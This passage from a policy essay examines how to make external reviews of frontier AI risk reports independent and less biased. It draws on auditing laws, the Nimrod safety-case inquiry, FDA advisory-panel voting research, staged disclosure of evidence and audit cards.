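| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, not enacted | Would require it of very large frontier developers, every six months | They would need a licence through the Department of Commerce |

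Illinois has the only enacted requirement in the table. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer must "retain" an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with one section of the law. That section requires, among other things, a published framework explaining how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied without deciding whether its models were safe. The word "retain" suggests that developers will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. If so, how much the law protects auditors will depend on what "financially independent" means when the developer pays them.

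Connecticut's program is voluntary, but companies that pass get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A favourable review could save a company money in court, which increases the temptation to look for a lenient reviewer. A company might find one among the five approved reviewers unless the state assigns them.

California also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration would help outsiders see who does this work, but would not by itself make the auditors independent.

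A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed reviewers from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. This would make it harder for a developer to intimidate a critical reviewer, but it would also protect reviewers who are merely careless.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under a threshold like this, reviewers can reach any verdict, but the law sets in advance which verdicts can lead to government action.

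### The cost of excluding experts

Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on reviewing by people with past connections to frontier developers would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the relevant skills. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at a charity, Longview Philanthropy.

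Even moderate rotation rules can require many people. Suppose four developers each host six evaluators, and every evaluator must spend two years away from frontier companies after each year inside one. Filling the 24 places would then take 72 qualified people, about twice METR's whole staff. This rule is stricter than anything Charnock and colleagues propose, but it shows why rotation is hard to staff. Waiting periods also make the job less attractive to people who might later want to work for a developer.

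Strictly excluding reviewers with financial ties can also lower the quality of verdicts. Average expertise on drug panels fell after Congress limited waivers for members with such ties. An AI evaluator who has never worked at a frontier company may not know which internal records to ask for, and so may rely more on the developer's account of what matters.

Under a compromise like the heart associations' rule, a developer's former employee could explain the developer's systems to the evaluation team but not help write the conclusions. The former employee might still influence the people who write them, as drug panel members with conflicts of interest could influence a discussion, but the team would at least know where the advice came from.

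Over time, a larger pool of reviewers would make strict rules easier to adopt. Kalkar and colleagues recommend training, certification and blind proficiency tests, in which evaluators handle a case without knowing it is a test. These tests could also show whether people with ties to developers judge the evidence differently, something a ban on them would not show.

### Reviewers who still believe the story

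Under these reforms, an administrator assigns the evaluators, a common fund pays them, nobody on the team has shares or a job offer, and the law guarantees access. Even if all the reforms succeed, the evaluators might still believe that humanity's future depends on this developer staying ahead.

The inequality B > q × L describes someone who knows that a report is misleading. A reviewer who sincerely believes a favourable verdict is not making that calculation, so removing B may change nothing. Pay for accuracy might encourage such a reviewer to look harder, but it was not enough for the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments, though their bonus was only three dollars.

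Random assignment can't add an outlook that the pool of evaluators lacks. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, that evaluators and company staff often share "similar schools of thought" about AI risk and could form an ideological "monoculture". If 80% of qualified evaluators share a developer's outlook, three picked at random will all share it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A fourth evaluator who repeated the test would catch a faulty measurement but would probably interpret the result the same way.

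The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to admit several organizations with different viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements. An administrator could require this, which would be fairer than excluding people for their beliefs. Readers could also see when a verdict depends heavily on who made it. But under the forum's letter, developers would choose the organizations, and they could pick ones that differ on minor questions and agree on the mission. An administrator would need a way to recognize which disagreements matter, and Kalkar and colleagues say that identifying ideological conflicts still needs research.

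## What reviewers should see and how they should decide

Even reviewers with guaranteed access and no financial ties can start a review already sure of the answer. Some procedures address this by controlling which question reviewers answer, what they read first and when they hear their colleagues' opinions. The evidence for these procedures comes mostly from aviation, forensic science and drug panels, and is much stronger for some procedures than for others.

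### A safety case that started from the answer

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and much of his report concerns the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough, and an AI risk report is the same kind of document.

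According to Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ had an independent role. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books), but it missed the most serious fire risks. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He thought that with proper care, the team would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

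Haddon-Cave called the exercise "archaeological", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The team dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for gaps. Thirty years of flying is real evidence, unlike a mission statement, but it can't rule out a rare fault that has not yet caused a fire. Involving an independent company did not help, because neither QinetiQ nor the ministry asked the right questions.

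The Nimrod inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and it found other causes too. In a 2013 speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*), Haddon-Cave also mentioned reorganization and funding cuts at the ministry. The Nimrod team's belief that the aircraft was safe came from experience, not from a story about the future. The case is still a useful warning for AI reviewers, who also receive a long document from people who already think the system is safe. Before opening it, a reviewer could list the dangers and tests that a good report should cover, then look for what is missing.

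The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009).

### Agreeing on the question and the pass mark

A reviewer who hopes a system will pass may decide, on seeing a weak result, that it is good enough. Agreeing on the pass mark beforehand makes this harder. The agreement also has to cover the test conditions, because an evaluator who chooses them afterwards can change whether the model passes. OpenAI cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Suppose a model passes if it completes fewer than 10% of a set of hacking tasks. If the 59% is a relative increase, a model that passes by completing 8% of the tasks on the small budget could complete nearly 13% on the large one and fail.

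Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to one version of a system and to stated uses, so a developer could not claim that a pass applied to its next model.

Before August 2007, members of FDA drug panels voted aloud in turn and could add remarks. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, studied 38 of these votes and found that members were sometimes answering different questions. Critics blamed financial ties for the result of the 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where the panel voted 17–15 to let Vioxx back on the market. But four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the count was 13 for and 15 against.

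A 2006 vote on whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis was even more confused. The panel voted 8–7 against, with one abstention, but four of the seven who voted yes meant only for short-term use. Another member asked whether the panel could vote separately on short-term and long-term use. The chair wanted a plain yes or no, and the member voted no, despite apparently holding a similar view to those four.

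Conditional votes changed the result in only one of the 38 cases, mainly because most panels were not closely divided. AI reviewers face the same problem when asked whether a risk is "acceptable", since one may have in mind a release to a few businesses and another a release to everyone. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends neutral questions with few qualifiers. Members should settle what a question means before they vote and explain their votes afterwards.

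Fixed pass marks have drawbacks. A model that completes 10.1% of the tasks is hardly more dangerous than one that completes 9.9%, yet a pass mark between them can make readers treat them very differently, as happened when students judged drug trials on either side of the usual significance level. Reviewers also can't set a pass mark for a danger no one has thought of, so they should be free to add questions later, as long as they label them as additions. None of this research tests whether fixing the criteria in advance makes a safety verdict more accurate.

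### Technical evidence before context

Forensic examiners often know things about a case that could bias them, such as whether a suspect has confessed. In 2021 the psychologists Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed a method for managing this, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded. Examiners see only information relevant to their task, and they study the evidence itself first. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners then receive the remaining information in an order that favours the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool that helps laboratories apply the method to real cases.

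The FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Government inspectors found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

Plenty of evidence shows that context can mislead. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines found confirmation bias. In a recent experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if they had read that this person had committed similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned that information at random.

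These studies show that irrelevant information changes judgments, but they don't show how many errors a laboratory avoids by revealing information in stages. Also, forensic examiners usually answer a narrow question, such as whether two prints match, whereas an AI reviewer may have to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

### A risk report in stages

Here is a passage from an invented risk report by an invented company, Halden.

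> Halden exists so that careful people build the AI that will end disease. We tested Halden-4 on 60 tasks that an intruder would have to complete to take over a company's network. It completed 9, and Halden-3 completed 6. Our industry-leading filters blocked 188 of 200 attempts to get this kind of help. We will sell Halden-4 only to verified businesses, and we can cut off any customer within an hour. Two less careful rivals will release similar models within weeks. The risk is very low, and every month of delay leads to more deaths.

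An editor who has no part in the verdict would first send the reviewer this version, along with the test records:

> The developer tested the model on 60 tasks that an intruder would have to complete to take over a company's network. The model completed 9, and the previous model completed 6. Filters blocked 188 of 200 attempts to get this kind of help.

The reviewer can now concentrate on what the numbers mean. The filters failed in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 46% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). The phrase "industry-leading" can lead reviewers to compare the filters with other companies' filters, which may also be too weak.

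After writing down a first estimate of the risk, the reviewer gets the rest in stages.

| Missing material | When the editor restores it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customers and the one-hour cut-off | After the first estimate, with the company's name and its record of keeping promises | These measures could prevent misuse, but only if the company carries them out |
| "The risk is very low" | After the reviewer has judged those measures | The reviewer can compare the company's conclusion with an independent one |
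| Rivals' plans and the cost of delay | After the final risk estimate, for whoever weighs the benefits | They affect the value of releasing now, not what the model can do |
| Careful people, the end of disease and "industry-leading" | Last, in the complete report | They say nothing about this model, but the reviewer can check that the editor cut nothing important |

The reviewer records a new estimate at each stage and gives a reason for any change. For example, a reviewer might estimate the probability of serious harm at 2% after seeing the test results, 1% after the customer restrictions and 0.5% after the mission statement. Anyone can check whether the restrictions justify the drop from 2% to 1%. The drop to 0.5% rests only on the mission statement, so the reviewer would have to defend it or withdraw it.

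### Where staging fails

Hiding a company's name may not work, because only a few companies build frontier models and a reviewer could often guess from the scores which one built the model. A developer's own evaluators already know. For them, presenting information in stages can delay a particular argument but cannot hide the outlook behind it. It also can't remove a belief that a reviewer has held for years.

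An editor may also cut relevant information. If Halden had written that it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, an editor might cut the sentence as self-praise. But it could also explain why the model completed only nine tasks, and a reviewer would want to know whether the model failed the others or refused to try them. Relevant information can bias people too, as *Biased and Biasing* points out, so showing it to reviewers later reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

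Staging would not have saved the Nimrod either, because its safety case was a mass of technical paper and the bias lay in which dangers the team had looked for. Removing a developer's adjectives does not make up for tests the developer never ran. To notice those gaps, the reviewer needs a list of expected tests.

### Separating risk from benefits, and appointing a critic

If one group estimates the risk and another weighs the benefits, the first group does not need to hear about rivals or cures. Drug panels do not separate these tasks. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, considered letting panel members score drugs on a scale, such as one to nine, instead of voting yes or no. Urfalino and Costa note that with scoring, panels would have provided detailed assessments and left the decision to the FDA. The institute found the idea intriguing but "too novel and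 formalistic", and preferred votes because they forced members to make up their minds.

A forced vote can hide how much risk each reviewer sees. Suppose the highest tolerable probability of harm is 1%, and five reviewers estimate it at 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 2% and 4%. Three would vote for release, but the average estimate is 1.46%, which is above the limit. If all five are equally well informed, the average is the better guide, and the majority would be wrong under the rule for releasing or waiting.

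Separating the groups also creates the risk that each will assume the other will stop a bad release. The group that weighs benefits must set its limit before it sees the estimates, or it can raise the limit just far enough to let the system through. Nobody appears to have tested whether separate groups reach better verdicts on AI.

Reviewers could also appoint someone to argue against the developer's case, though the evidence for this is indirect. The FDA statistician's critical review may have helped the aducanumab panel resist the case for approval, and participants in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment who read both sides found the case harder than those who got only the defence's side.

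But people assigned to one side tend to start believing it, as Moore and colleagues' agents did. The critic should therefore not contribute to the final risk estimate, and someone else should do the job next time. The critic should also object if a risk report exaggerates a danger.

### When drug panels began voting at the same time

In August 2007 the FDA's panels switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. Members usually vote by pressing a button, then state their votes and reasons for the record. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call this "secret-public" voting, because nobody knows how the others are voting until everyone has finished. The FDA worried that early votes could create momentum, especially in front of what it called "a passionate public", a phrase that fits the flibanserin and eteplirsen hearings.

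Researchers have compared votes before and after the change. Urfalino and Costa's 2010 draft covers six committees. Newham and Midjord's *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021) uses 10,466 individual votes on drugs. The most detailed analysis, Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices.

| Study | Period | Questions put to a vote | Unanimous before | Unanimous after |
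|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 2005–2009 | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 1996–2014 | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1999–2016 | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

A nine-point fall could easily occur by chance in the smallest sample, but not in the larger ones. After adjusting for product type, question wording and panel make-up, Chan and Markou estimated a fall of about 12 points instead of 19. All three studies cover many of the same meetings, so they are not independent confirmations.

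Newham and Midjord think members had been following each other. In their model, every expert has a private opinion, and some experts also take account of earlier votes. They use the simultaneous votes to measure how often experts agree when they can't copy, and from that they estimate how much of the agreement in votes cast in turn came from copying. They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn were the opposite of what the member would otherwise have chosen. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular ones.

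Chan and Markou give more weight to the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes have less reason to question those colleagues beforehand. After 2007, members addressed more of their questions to each other, speaking time was more even, and the conversation covered more subjects. Chan and Markou measured the range of subjects by how widely the meanings of the words in a transcript were spread, and they attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to the wider range. The rest of the fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is imprecise, so copying may still have mattered.

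The new system may also have produced better advice. Among drugs that panels recommended and the FDA approved, companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of 70 from the old period and 5 of 145 from the new one. Of the drugs approved without a black-box warning, 14 of 43 from the old period later got one, compared with 6 of 68 from the new. Panels recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the change, so they had not simply become stricter.

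The difference in withdrawals could be due to chance. The fall in warnings is clearer, and it remained after Chan and Markou adjusted for older drugs having been on sale longer. But in their data, the FDA also put a black-box warning on 53% of the drugs at approval in the new period, up from 39%. Panels could have become better at spotting dangers, or the FDA could have become quicker to issue warnings after the Vioxx scandal. Every panel changed its voting system at once, so there is no comparison group, and Congress tightened the rules on financial ties in the same year.

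Voting at the same time also doesn't change the order in which people speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. If late speakers had merely copied earlier ones, they should have been less likely to be in the minority. Perhaps the early speakers had won over the majority before the others spoke.

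AI reviewers could sensibly write down their own estimates and reasons before anyone speaks, discuss the evidence, and then submit final estimates at the same time. This fits well with Urfalino and Costa's distinction between reasons and judgments. Reviewers should share their reasons freely but form their judgments separately. This procedure protects them from one another's influence, but not from a bias they already share.

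### Publishing disagreement

The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants the public to know which expert holds which opinion. Urfalino and Costa cite the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who generally favoured open voting because it makes voters answer to public opinion, but made an exception where it would leave them vulnerable to particular interests. AI evaluators may be in that position, since a handful of developers control access to models and offer many of the jobs. A report could include each reviewer's estimate and reasons without names, but outsiders could not then check whether the most lenient reviewer had a tie to the developer.

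Whoever makes the final decision should also respond to the reviewers who disagreed with it. The FDA rarely explains why it has approved a drug against a panel's advice, according to RAPS. It did explain its approval of aducanumab, and Daval and colleagues recommended that written response as a model, though giving reasons for a decision does not make it correct. An AI developer could similarly publish its response to each reviewer who thought the risk was too high.

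### What an audit card would disclose

Readers of an AI evaluation often learn little about how it came about. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. It would have six parts:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date
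- how they tested it and interpreted the scores
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who checked the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

In every part, auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each part 0, 1 or 2 points for completeness. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three reports, all from developers, got any points for selection and payment. Reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute got none. The scores cover only what was in the reports, and METR, for one, describes its funding elsewhere. METR's 2026 reports also disclose much more than its earlier ones.

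Only three of the 20 reports described the auditors' backgrounds. Staufer and colleagues include "positionality" (the standpoint from which someone approaches the work) in this background, and would allow anonymous or combined answers. A team could state, for instance, that four of its five members went into the review believing the developer was more careful than its rivals. It could also report what its members read at each stage and how their estimates changed, which the proposed card does not specifically cover. A card would help readers judge a review, but filling one in would not make the reviewers less biased.

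### An experiment on mission narratives

Researchers could test the effect of a mission narrative directly by randomly assigning reviewers to read a risk report with or without it. Both versions must contain identical evidence, unlike those in some of the experiments on spin. The version without the narrative should include neutral text of the same length, such as a history of the company's offices.

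Reviewers would separately estimate the probability of serious harm, the size of that harm and the value of an early release, and then give a verdict. The researchers could also plant errors in the report, some that make the system look safer and some that make it look more dangerous. If the narrative leads people to check only unwelcome results, reviewers who read it should find fewer of the errors that make the system look safer. The analysis should allow for an effect in either direction, since a narrative that emphasises danger might make reviewers stricter.

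The number of reviewers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the narrative would give a more lenient rating than a random reader of the neutral version about 58% of the time, instead of 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

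2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 reviewers

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. That makes 350 people, ten times METR's whole staff. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take nine times as many.

A small field could manage if each person reviewed several reports, half with the narrative and half without. Every report would exist in both versions, and chance would decide who got which. Comparing reviewers with themselves removes the difference between strict and lenient people. Let s be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from this difference, after allowing for some reports describing riskier systems than others, and let k be the number of reports that each person reads in each version. The total number of reviewers is then

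2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − s) / (k × 0.3²)

The table assumes that s is 0.5. The researchers would have to check this in a pilot, because if s were only 0.2, a study with six reports per reviewer would need 47 reviewers instead of 30.

| Reports per reviewer | Reviewers needed | Reviews in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 2 | 88 | 176 |
| 4 | 44 | 176 |
| 6 | 30 | 180 |

The last design would take 180 working days at a day per report, not much more than the 28 person-weeks METR spent on its assessment at Anthropic. But reviewers who see several reports may guess the study's purpose, so the researchers should ask them at the end whether they did. A narrative in one report could also influence how someone reads the next. And the effect may vary between reports, in which case six are too few to represent risk reports in general.

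Reviewers who already believe a developer's story might also not react to reading it again. Finding no effect could therefore mean either that such stories have no influence or that they influenced the reviewers years earlier. To help tell which, the researchers could ask about reviewers' beliefs some weeks beforehand and include safety engineers from fields such as aviation. If the engineers reacted to the narrative and the AI reviewers did not, the AI reviewers might be more resistant to it or might already have absorbed it. Comparing the two groups' ratings of the neutral reports would offer a clue, though the groups may differ in other ways because people are not randomly assigned to professions.
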